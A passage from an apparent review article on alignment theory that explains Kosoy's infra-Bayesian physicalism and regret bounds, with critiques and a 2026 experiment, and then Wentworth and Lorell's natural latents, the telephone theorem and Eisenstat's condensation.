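No theorem fully covers any of these steps. Finding agents depends on the candidate measure and on physicalism, and inferring goals depends on a corrected version of the failed conjecture. Kosoy's argument that the user would find the machine's beliefs acceptable depends on another informal conjecture, that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence reach similar conclusions. She planned to solve the five problems, then build a rigorous toy model of the protocol, and make its assumptions realistic before anyone implemented it. In 2023 she said that the protocol had not yet reached the toy-model stage and that most of the work remained.

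### Physicalism and the monotonicity principle

The first milestone after the original infra-Bayesian sequence was Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she published in November 2021 with two posts of proofs. It addresses the problem of an agent giving its own viewpoint special status. AIXI prefers hypotheses that give a simple account of its own observations, whereas physicists prefer simple equations for particles and fields. The same physics would be enormously complicated if it were written as equations for the colour at each point on someone's retina.

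A physicalist hypothesis describes the state of the universe and the outputs of programs together. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from that program would require a different physical state. When a pocket calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8, the display depends on the product, so the universe runs that multiplication. An agent is a program, and its goals concern which programs run and what they output, so two agents can have the same goal without sharing any observations.

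This also bears on the danger that a machine comes to believe it is in a simulation. A very influential agent might suspect that somebody is simulating its particular experiences to manipulate it, while a less influential person nearby would have less reason to suspect this. But simulating the agent's surroundings means simulating the person too. Kosoy argues that if both are physicalists, the person also expects to be in the simulation, so the two consider it about equally likely.

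The theory has no general update rule, so a physicalist agent's updated beliefs are not well defined in the usual sense. It also imposes the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy called "a bizarre constraint on values". Under this principle, an agent can never count the running of a program as bad, so it cannot want fewer suffering minds, although it can want more happy ones.

David Matolcsi, a SERI MATS scholar who studied infra-Bayesianism, argued in April 2023 that the principle follows naturally from worst-case reasoning. A hypothesis leaves most of the universe's fine detail open, and an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about it, namely that it already contains every kind of torture and no ice cream. If extra copies of an experience count for little, preventing one torture achieves almost nothing because the agent assumes the same torture is happening elsewhere, while serving one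 ice cream still helps because it assumes there are none elsewhere. An ordinary agent has no reason to think that hidden tortures outnumber hidden ice creams, so it still tries to prevent torture. Matolcsi noted that counting every copy in full would remove the problem, but physicalism relies heavily on extra copies counting for less.

Under the alignment protocol, a machine could therefore ignore a user's wish that certain programs not run. Kosoy suggested that the loss might be small, because the machine would have little incentive to run such programs. But in a later update to her article, she called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue" with the framework and reported a proposed solution. Marcus Ogren, her spouse, published a version of physicalism without the principle in April 2025. LessWrong's index of infra-Bayesianism posts shows no comments on Ogren's version, so the repair has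 had less public scrutiny than the problem.

### What a regret bound promises

The agenda's other milestones are regret bounds, and what they guarantee depends on the benchmark. In ordinary learning theory, the benchmark is the best policy for the true environment. In the infra-Bayesian version, each hypothesis is a law, which assigns each action a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The agent's regret under a law is its worst-case loss minus the smallest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve under it. A set of laws is learnable if one way of acting brings the average regret per step towards zero under every law in the set as the agent's lifetime grows.

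Some sets of hypotheses are not learnable by any method. Suppose that in one world, the agent's first press of a button leads to permanent reward or permanent punishment, depending on which button it presses, and in another world the buttons are swapped. No policy does well in both worlds. Learning theorists call such irreversible choices traps, and neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of them. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) sets traps aside and presents two theorems on what infra-Bayesian agents can learn.

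One theorem concerns bandits, problems in which the agent chooses afresh among the same actions each round. In the infra-Bayesian version, each action has a fixed credal set, and Murphy, who knows the agent's policy, picks a distribution from that set each round. All sets of such laws are learnable. In the proof, the agent plays whichever action has the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Murphy can make a bad action look good only by giving it good outcomes, and once the outcomes turn bad, its average falls and the agent switches. Kosoy proved the other theorem, which covers worlds with finitely many hidden states, provided that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

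Neither theorem gives a rate, but a standard device from bandit theory supplies one for the simplest case. Suppose there are K slot machines and N rounds, and each play pays between 0 and 1. All the law promises about a machine is a minimum average payment. The best of these minimums is g, so an agent that knew the law could guarantee itself gN on average. An agent that does not know the law can give each machine a score, its average payment so far plus a margin of √(ln N / n), where n is the number of times the agent has played it. After trying each machine once, the agent always plays the one with the highest score. Its expected total then falls short of gN by at most

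√(K × N × ln N) + K + 1.

Because the margin allows for bad luck, there is a probability of at least 1 − 1/N that the best machine's score never drops below g. Any machine the agent plays then also has a score of at least g, which limits how far each machine's total can fall behind.

- N is the number of rounds. Because it is under the square root, the shortfall grows more slowly than N, and the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.
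- K is the number of machines, and it is there because the agent has to test each of them.
- ln N is the price of a margin that holds in every round and not just in one.
- The final K + 1 covers one unlucky play on each machine and the small chance that the margin fails.

With two machines, the shortfall is at most about 432 over 10,000 rounds, or 4 per cent of a full payment per round. Over a million rounds it is at most about 5,260, or half a per cent. The bound is the same however cleverly Murphy plays. But it measures the shortfall against gN, so if a machine pays well above its minimum, the agent is not guaranteed any of the extra.

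Learning theorists also use agnostic learning to handle false hypotheses. Its bounds have one term that grows more slowly than the number of steps and another equal to the number of steps times the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis. If every hypothesis is slightly wrong, the agent may therefore lose a little on every step forever. An infra-Bayesian bound doesn't have the second term as long as some law in the class is true, and a law can be true without describing everything. Kosoy showed that a law can also express the agnostic benchmark, so agnostic learning can be treated as a special case of infra-Bayesian learning.

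Regret bounds are harder to prove for richer worlds. A counterexample from Kosoy rules out the hoped-for kind, in which regret depends on how long the world takes to describe, how long it takes to get from one state to another, and the number of steps raised to some power below 1. The counterexample is a terminal that rewards the agent only while the right password is entered. With a 20-bit password, the world takes little more than 20 bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 40 steps, but guessing the password takes about 10 million steps on average. Each extra bit roughly doubles the search time but adds only a little to the description length and the travel time. Kosoy proposes treating the password as pure chance that no learner should be expected to master, but that was still a research direction in 2023.

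### From bandits to ambiguous predictions

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) was Kosoy's first paper on regret under credal sets. Each action has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, and the agent knows only a class of hypotheses that includes the true one. For classes that resemble linear bandits, in which an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features, she gave an algorithm and proved an upper bound on its regret. She also proved lower bounds for particular cases. Matolcsi, who knew of the results before publication, described the bounds as similar to those for classical bandits.

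In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Each model in their framework assigns every decision a convex set of possible distributions over outcomes, and nature can choose from that set adversarially, based on everything that has happened so far. Their main tool extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to learn which model is right. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they determine whether a class of models is learnable with regret that grows as time raised to some power below 1. In two special cases, linear bandits and environments with a small number of states, the bounds improve on earlier ones, but the paper does not address how much computation the agent would need.

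*Ambiguous Online Learning*, also from 2025, returns to prediction and lets the learner name several possible labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the true label and no label that is "predictably wrong", that is, ruled out by the true hypothesis. Under the copying rule for bits, the learner should name both 0 and 1 for an odd bit, but only the copy for an even bit, where naming both would be a mistake. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups. In the first, the best learner's mistakes stay below a fixed number. In the second, they grow with the square root of the number of rounds. In the third, they grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner never really learns.

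These papers fill in much of the second row of the table of problems. They concern learners who face a known class of possibilities, and they mostly leave computation aside. In her update, Kosoy described the search for a prior that is both rich and tractable as "still very much open". A simple result for more than one agent is that two infra-Bayesian agents that can randomise converge to an equilibrium in a zero-sum game if each has the right kind of hypothesis about the game, because each can treat the other as Murphy. Outside zero-sum games, Kosoy regards an approach by Hanna Gabor, called infra-Bayesian haggling, as the most promising.

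### What low regret leaves open

Matolcsi argues in a technical post that, in the classical theory, an agent with low regret under its own hypotheses may not behave sensibly in a world outside them. Suppose an agent believes that its observations are independent random draws. Its policy is to take a useless action that lowers its reward as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to stop permanently once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis it holds, the pattern breaks almost at once, so the policy has very low regret. But if the observations really do alternate, the agent keeps taking the useless action forever.

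Infra-Bayesian agents can have the same flaw, but adding a suitable law to those the agent considers removes it. Suppose the agent loses 3 when it observes 1 and loses 1 when it takes the useless action. If Murphy can choose the observations freely, he does best by always showing 1, which makes the agent lose 3 per round. The alternating pattern would make the flawed agent lose only 2.5 per round, 1.5 from the observations and 1 from the useless action, so Murphy never shows it and the flawed policy still has low regret. But if the agent also considers a law under which every other observation must be 0, Murphy can make a sensible agent lose only 1.5 per round under that law, while the flawed one loses 2.5. The flawed policy then has high regret, so an agent that learns the class cannot have it.

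The law does not have to describe the whole pattern. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observation is 1 at every position that is a square-free number (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). No hypothesis with finitely many states predicts this sequence, but a law with finitely many states can require a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leave the rest to Murphy. Under this law, with the costs above, Murphy can make a sensible agent lose at most 2 per round. If the agent has a flaw that the square-free pattern triggers, Murphy can show that pattern and make it lose about 2.8, so even this rough law is enough to rule out the flaw.

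Matolcsi concluded that the theory improves on classical guarantees, but that what it can prove about general environments is "pretty weak". The agent needs laws that come close to explaining everything good that happens to it. He imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws explains why Murphy would be so generous, so none of them limits what the agent might do next, and it may touch the stove. Laws that cap the average loss caused by the rest of the world seemed to solve this, but each law must specify the period over which to average. A fixed period fails in a world whose good and bad spells keep getting longer. If the period grows with the agent's lifespan, the hypotheses depend on the lifespan too, and the definition of learning no longer works.

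Kosoy replied that an agent in this position is exploring, as early chemists did when their experiments looked foolish, and that any agent that learns has to explore. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove and was losing its guarantee because of the weather. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound alone does not rule out touching the stove, but said that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it.

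Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would rule the behaviour out. Suppose that a bad observation carries a loss of 1, a good one carries no loss, and a pointless action adds a loss of 0.1. Under total ignorance, Murphy always shows the bad observation, so taking the pointless action only after a good observation is as good as never taking it. Adding a little random noise to the world makes good observations appear occasionally, and the pointless action is then no longer optimal. But when Kosoy tried to require this of learners in general, she found that two laws can both be true of the same world and have no optimal policy in common. She withdrew the proposal and tentatively suggested that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

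Matolcsi published a less technical companion, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, on the same day as his technical post. In it he doubts whether theory can determine which laws are detailed enough for the real world and still small enough for an agent to hold. He also asked Kosoy whether powerful AI systems are likely to be infra-Bayesian. She guessed that they are, and that the theory would be informative about real systems as approximations to the ideal. Matolcsi found it easy to imagine that the first AI systems capable of destroying the world would not be very coherent. Whether powerful AI systems will be infra-Bayesian is partly an empirical question, so no regret bound can settle it.

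### The first experiment

Until 2026 the theory had little connection with working software. In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues published *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which describes what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored his 14 co-authors, and Kairos and the SPAR research programme provided money and logistical support. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author, and no author lists CORAL as an affiliation.

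Their agent stores only the corner points of each set of distributions, which are enough to find the worst case. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four bandit problems. In a Newcomb problem with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in a second, it took only the second box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent and both when it was below, which is optimal. They had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

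In another test, one arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range, and some of these agents chose the first arm. The authors acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

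The last test is the only one in which the agent learns under ambiguity. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent has a prior of either 99 or 1 per cent that it is.

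| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. The figures fit runs of 100 plays in which the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of disaster per play. On those numbers, the trapped arm is worth 0.7 minus 10 times the probability that the world is risky, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 once that probability exceeds 4 per cent. A Bayesian that thought the danger even 5 per cent likely would therefore also avoid the trap once it knew which arm was which.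 The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage in the table depends on comparing it with a Bayesian that gave a 1 per cent chance to something that was true 99 per cent of the time.

In safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent lost 0.4 on nearly every play, because it worked out which arm paid better and then avoided it. Aryal and colleagues report that its regret, measured against someone who knows the true world, grows in proportion to time. This is consistent with the theorems, which compare the agent with the best guarantee available to someone who knows only the law. An agent that takes the lower-paying arm because the other might be trapped can meet that guarantee and still lose 0.4 a play compared with someone who knows the true world. The agent handles only small problems in which nothing carries over from one decision to the next, though Aryal and colleagues say they have begun work on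 problems with several steps.

### How outsiders found the theory

Few people outside the programme have checked its mathematics in public, partly because it is hard to read. In March 2022 Kosoy helped advertise a job for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. A year later John Wentworth, whose own work is on natural abstractions, offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No entry did quite what he had asked. In May 2023 he paid three-quarters of the money to Matolcsi for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, which he called the best conceptual explanation he had seen. It contains no mathematics, so it does not connect the ideas to the theorems. Matolcsi also wrote the most detailed critique of the theory. The LessWrong index lists at least eight attempts to introduce the theory between 2021 and 2025.

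Another reader, Vinayak Pathak, accepted that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but doubted that learning always requires an exact simulation. If a rough model is often good enough, non-realizability is a smaller problem than the agenda assumes. Rough models fail in the conjuror and stove examples, but how often an agent would meet such cases in the real world is an open question.

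Reviewers of Kosoy's 2023 article on LessWrong disagreed mainly about priorities. One thought the agenda was underrated and had recommended the article to mathematicians. This reviewer argued that if AI systems end up doing alignment research, somebody will need to have worked out which problems they should solve, and that Kosoy's list is a good candidate. Another found the agenda "aesthetically nice" but thought that research on superintelligence in the setting of AIXI did less to reduce existential risk than agendas that rely on automating research. A third called the agenda very promising and wanted to see it combined with methods for supervising and controlling AI systems.

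## How natural latents define a concept that different minds can share

Under Kosoy's alignment protocol, a machine has to work out what its user wants. People want things such as clean rivers and honest friends, but a machine could predict the world as well as they do without any internal variable that represents a river. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads different minds to similar concepts. If it is true, such mismatches between human and machine concepts should be uncommon.

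In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when different minds are guaranteed to arrive at the same concepts. Accurate prediction is not enough, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Wentworth and Lorell still see two signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it, and there are similarities among trained neural networks.

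### What survives a long chain of messages

Wentworth's early result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a single yes-or-no answer, and each player passes on the opposite of what they heard one time in twenty. The second player has 0.71 bits of information about the original answer, the eleventh has about 0.09 bits, and the fifty-first has about 0.00002. But if the message is longer and every player reliably preserves the number of words, the word count reaches the end of the line, however long the line is.

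The theorem generalises this. Each message depends only on the one before it, so the information it carries about the original can never increase. It can't fall below zero either, so it settles at some level. Once it has, each message carries as much information about the original as the one before, so someone who reads either message arrives at the same probabilities for what the original was. These probabilities, calculated from either message, match with certainty. Wentworth calls such a match a deterministic constraint, and he concludes that only deterministic constraints can carry information over a long distance.

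His main example is a sealed box of gas, in which the messages are successive snapshots of all the molecules. Collisions amplify the smallest uncertainty about a molecule's position, so an early snapshot soon becomes useless for predicting where any molecule is. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume are the same in every snapshot, so anyone who wants to predict the gas far into the future needs only these three quantities. They are equivalent to the temperature, density and pressure that physicists use.

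The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, with a small random error in each cut, and throws the third away. They then repeat this with each new piece. No piece is exactly as long as the one it was copied from, but the average length changes less with each generation, because there are twice as many errors to average out each time. However many generations pass, the average is typically no further from the original length than a single cut would be. If each piece had only one successor, the typical error after 100 generations would be ten times that of a single cut.

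One reader who worked through the proof thought the theorem showed very little. He took its second half to show only that information cannot keep being lost forever, and he had no idea how to find the conserved quantities in a general system. The theorem guarantees that these quantities exist, but the proof describes them only as probability distributions over every possible original message, which would be far too unwieldy to use for a real system. Another reader pointed out that every pixel in a person's field of view carries information from a distance, while the person's model of the world contains far less information than that.

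### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents replace the long chain with two parts of the world, X1 and X2, which each contain many details. A latent variable is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the latent variable, X1 and X2 are independent, so it accounts for everything the parts have in common.
- **Redundancy:** someone who sees only X1 can work out the latent variable, and so can someone who sees only X2.

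In a gas at equilibrium, temperature at least approximately meets both conditions over two well-separated chunks. It can be measured from either chunk, and once it is known, the positions of the molecules in one chunk don't help predict the other. The idea also covers everyday categories such as dogs. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs, but the markings of a particular dog are not part of it.

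The conditions can be stated exactly for three fair coin tosses with results S, A and B. One part, X1, consists of S and A, and the other, X2, consists of S and B. The mediation error is the number of bits of information that the parts still share once the latent variable is known. The redundancy error is the number of bits of uncertainty about the latent variable that remain after seeing one part, using whichever part leaves more uncertainty.

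| Candidate | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 |
| S and A together | 0 | 1 bit |
| A constant | 1 bit | 0 |

The shared toss S is a natural latent. S and A together fail the redundancy condition, because X2 contains no information about A. A constant can be worked out from either part, but it does not explain the toss that the two parts share.

Real observations are noisy. Suppose that X1 and X2 each contain, instead of S itself, a copy of S that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the copying errors are independent, S still mediates exactly. But someone who sees only one copy is left with 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) = 0.286 bits of uncertainty about S, which is the redundancy error.

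Other candidates do worse. The copy in X1 also mediates exactly, but someone who sees only X2 is left with 0.453 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant leaves unexplained the 0.547 bits of information that X1 and X2 share. If each part has three independent copies of S, the redundancy error of S falls to about 0.04 bits, and with five copies it is below 0.01. Temperature works so well because each chunk of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, all of which carry information about it.

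### When one agent's latent must be a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. It assumes that they agree on how to divide the world into two parts, X1 and X2, make the same predictions about them, and each use a latent variable that mediates between the two parts. They can disagree about everything else. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of his could then work out the value of hers.

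A natural latent is enough because each value of Bob's latent variable goes with only one value of Alice's. Once Bob's value is fixed, X1 and X2 are independent. If Alice's value could then still be either red or blue, there would be some chance that X1 indicates red while X2 indicates blue. Redundancy rules this out, because X1 and X2 always indicate the same value.

The proof of the other direction uses the fact that X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, because once Bob knows X1, learning X2 gives him no more information about it. X2 is a mediator for the same reason. Bob could use either as his latent variable, so Alice's must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition. This half of the proof relies on Bob being free to use any mediator. If Alice knew that he used only mediators of some special kind, her latent variable might not need to be natural.

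In the three-coin example, Bob might use S, S with A, or all three tosses, and Alice can always recover S from what he uses. If she used S and A and Bob used S and B, she could not recover A from his variables. The theorem also implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest variable that each part determines on its own. If both agents use natural latents over the same parts, their latents match one-to-one, and the agents differ only in how they label the values.

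The approximate form limits how uncertain Alice's latent variable can be for someone who knows Bob's:

uncertainty ≤ Bob's mediation error + Alice's redundancy error from X1 + Alice's redundancy error from X2

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. Someone who sees the first batch knows Carol's result from it, while someone who sees only the second has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result. This bound is twice as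 large as it needs to be, because it counts the same redundancy error for both batches, although the error for the first batch is zero.

With many parts, the errors add up and the bound becomes weak. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend splitting 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500. Each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, while a single roll gives little information about it.

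The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not show how to find it. Alice and Bob would still have to discover which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. The theorem also does not guarantee that any two parts have a natural latent between them.

### Strict and weak versions

Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker form of redundancy. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up below a certain temperature, and a bather gets goose pimples below the same temperature. The exact temperature fails the strict condition because it cannot be worked out from either the mirror or the goose pimples. It meets the weak condition, which requires only that someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples. The example also has a strict natural latent, which is whether the temperature is below the threshold.

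*Minimal motivation of natural latents* explains that, under the weak version, one agent's latent variable can be computed from the other's only with the help of some independent noise. Wentworth and Lorell suspected that wherever an approximate weak natural latent exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error, so one could always use the strict version instead. This is easy to show when the errors are exactly zero. They offered a bounty for a proof of the approximate case, then published their own.

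A step in that proof turned out to be invalid. The forum version of *Natural Latents* describes the flaw as fatal and the problem as still open. A note on the original proof, apparently written later, announces a new proof a year on. The outcome affects how many situations the strict version covers, but not the theorem about Alice and Bob, since the paper uses the strict version throughout.

### What noise does to exact natural latents

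*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects natural latents to two older measures of what X1 and X2 have in common. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner measured the information in the largest variable that someone could compute exactly from either part alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner measured the information that the simplest exact mediator carries. Mutual information, the usual measure of how many bits one part reveals about the other, always lies between these two measures.

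| | Gács and Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts contain S | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each copy of S is wrong 5% of the time | 0 | 0.547 bits | 0.880 bits |

An exact natural latent exists only when the three measures agree. Any noise that makes every combination of values possible reduces the Gács–Körner measure to zero, however rare some combinations are. If X1 is a fair coin toss and X2 is a copy that a fresh toss replaces 1 per cent of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits, but no information can be computed with certainty both from X1 alone and from X2 alone. So in practice, a useful theory of natural latents has to be about approximate ones.

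How small can the errors be? *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), the sequel, measures weak redundancy by how much each part would add to what the other already reveals about the latent variable. For any latent variable and any two parts, the errors obey an identity:

sum of the two redundancy errors = information the latent variable has about the parts + mediation error − mutual information

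For S in the noisy example, the right-hand side is 0.880 + 0 − 0.547, or 0.333 bits, which is 0.167 bits for each part. No exact mediator can carry less information than Wyner's measure, so 0.333 bits is the lowest possible total for any latent variable that explains everything the two copies share.

The identity implies that, for two normally distributed measurements, if the latent variable must explain everything they share, the redundancy error of at least one measurement rises towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike. Strangely, it drops to zero only if they are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, and the best compromise has errors of about a fifth of a bit each when the measurements are nearly the same.

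The half bit also appears with a biased coin. If Alice and Bob each see an equally long run of tosses, Bob's run doubles Alice's data about the bias. This halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. The bias is still useful as a shared concept, since two runs of 500 tosses have about 3.4 bits in common. But a larger sample will not remove the half-bit error, and a coarser concept such as "it favours heads" would reduce it only by leaving most of those 3.4 bits unexplained.

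### The tiny mixtures counterexample

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X1 and X2, which a person and a neural network never will. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that the theorem's conclusion can fail when the predictions are only nearly the same.

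Their example is a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by about 50 bits, meaning that 50 bits of evidence would be enough to bring either one's beliefs close to the other's. This difference seems small for a system with a million bits.

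For Alice, the input is a natural latent, because it accounts for the output and she can read it off either end of the channel. For Bob, the two ends have almost nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, although the error in each case is only about a billionth of a bit. Making the channel larger and the probabilities smaller widens this gap while keeping the errors tiny, so no general bound on the gap can depend only on the errors and on how close the predictions are in this sense.

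Readers disagreed about how damaging this is. One argued that concepts should be able to change on little evidence, giving the example of a short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. The paper contains very few bits compared with the brain itself, but it can reorganise how neuroscientists describe the brain. Other readers made a similar point about phase changes, and one suggested that a person in Alice's position would keep the two hypotheses separate, with a set of concepts for each. Another doubted that the difference between a network's training data and a person's experience resembles the difference between a working line and a broken one.

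Wentworth and Lorell's most developed repair builds the latent variable by randomly redrawing each part from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two latent variables built this way still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound of this kind, which grows with the number of parts and which they called "mediocre". A related theorem concerns a weighted blend of several models, such as an average of analysts' forecasts of share prices. If a latent variable is approximately natural for the blend and remains so when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model.

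### Condensation

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat, who works on agent foundations, published a second formal theory of concepts, called condensation. It also describes when different minds will end up with the same latent variables, but it starts from how much space it takes to store information. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) contrasts it with Claude Shannon's theory of coding, in which everything has to be encoded. His *Condensation and relevance* compares compression, which mashes all the information together, with condensation, which sorts it into separate droplets so that a typical question requires only a few of them.

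A condensation of a set of observed variables attaches a latent variable to each group of them, though many of these latent variables will be empty. Each observed variable must be recoverable from the latent variables of the groups it belongs to. The score for any selection of observed variables is the total size, in bits, of the latent variables of all groups that contain at least one of them. Each latent variable counts only for what it adds to the latent variables of larger groups that contain its group. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the selected variables, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every selection.

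In the first version of the three-coin example, the perfect condensation attaches S to both parts, A to X1 and B to X2.

| What the parts share | Score for X1 | Score for X2 | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| S, A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing, so each part stores its own S | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If too much is shared, someone who needs only X1 also retrieves B, and if too little is shared, S is stored twice. The latent variable that avoids both kinds of waste is S, which also satisfies mediation and redundancy. With the noisy copies, the score for X1 exceeds the minimum by 0.286 bits if the parts share S, because storing S takes that many more bits than the information X1 contains about S. This excess equals the earlier redundancy error.

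The two theories differ when there are three or more parts. Suppose three diaries all record whether it rained, and two of them also record whether there was a party. The three diaries have no exact natural latent. The rain alone fails mediation because it leaves the two mentions of the party unexplained, and the rain and the party together fail redundancy because the third diary doesn't mention the party. A condensation instead attaches the rain to all three diaries and the party to two. In the same way, it can describe a hierarchy of concepts, such as clusters of data points that fall into larger groups.

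Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same variables, the latent variables for a group and all larger groups containing it in one condensation determine the matching latent variables in the other. For the diaries, any two perfect condensations agree about the rain, and about the rain and the party taken together. But one could store whether there was a party while the other stores whether the answers about rain and party were the same. Anyone who knows whether it rained can work out either from the other. Eisenstat also has a version for imperfect condensations, which allows for information that has leaked from one concept into its neighbours.

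Condensation is closely related to natural latents. A condensation is perfect only if each latent variable can be computed from any single observed variable it contributes to (redundancy) and the latent variables are independent of one another in a way that plays the role of mediation. Any approximate natural latent can be turned into an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, the latent variables that contribute to more than one observed variable together form a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered from all the observed variables but one. For exact natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell's result that any two match is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

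Neither theory explains where the parts come from. Alice and Bob must already divide the world in the same way, and two condensations can be compared only if they describe the same observed variables. Someone who treated each page of the diaries as a separate part, or all three diaries as one part, could get different concepts from the same words.

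## What the natural abstractions programme has claimed and how critics answer

Wentworth expects natural latents to be common in the world and recoverable from neural networks. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not prove either claim. Since 2021 he has reported about once a year on his progress and what he expects next.

### From a linear start to a missed demonstration

Wentworth began the project in 2021 with three hypotheses. The first was that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to what happens far away. The second was that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. The third was that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. To test these hypotheses, he planned to simulate realistic systems, compute the summaries, check whether people would recognise them, and look for the same summaries inside a trained predictor.

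Wentworth first needed an efficient way to compute a summary. The obvious method lists every possible state of one part of a system, such as a chunk of a chair. If the chunk had 100 patches of wood and each could be in ten states, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows. He had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and he hoped to treat other systems as linear over small regions. But the information that a chaotic system destroys depends on the whole path it follows, so it can't be found by examining small regions.

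In his six-month report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (September 2021), he gave up that approach and presented two theorems. The first was the Telephone Theorem, whose central condition he had found months earlier but dropped because it seemed to apply only to deterministic systems. The second extended the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an older result about when a long list of observations has a short summary. He felt "very close" to a program that could take a detailed simulation and output its natural abstractions.

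In *The Plan* (December 2021), John Wentworth expected to have efficient algorithms to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to neural networks. He compared the tool he wanted to the thermometer, which gave physicists a standard way to measure heat. He also expected alignment researchers to settle on shared questions and methods within about five years. He thought human-level AI was probably 10 to 15 years away and gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time.

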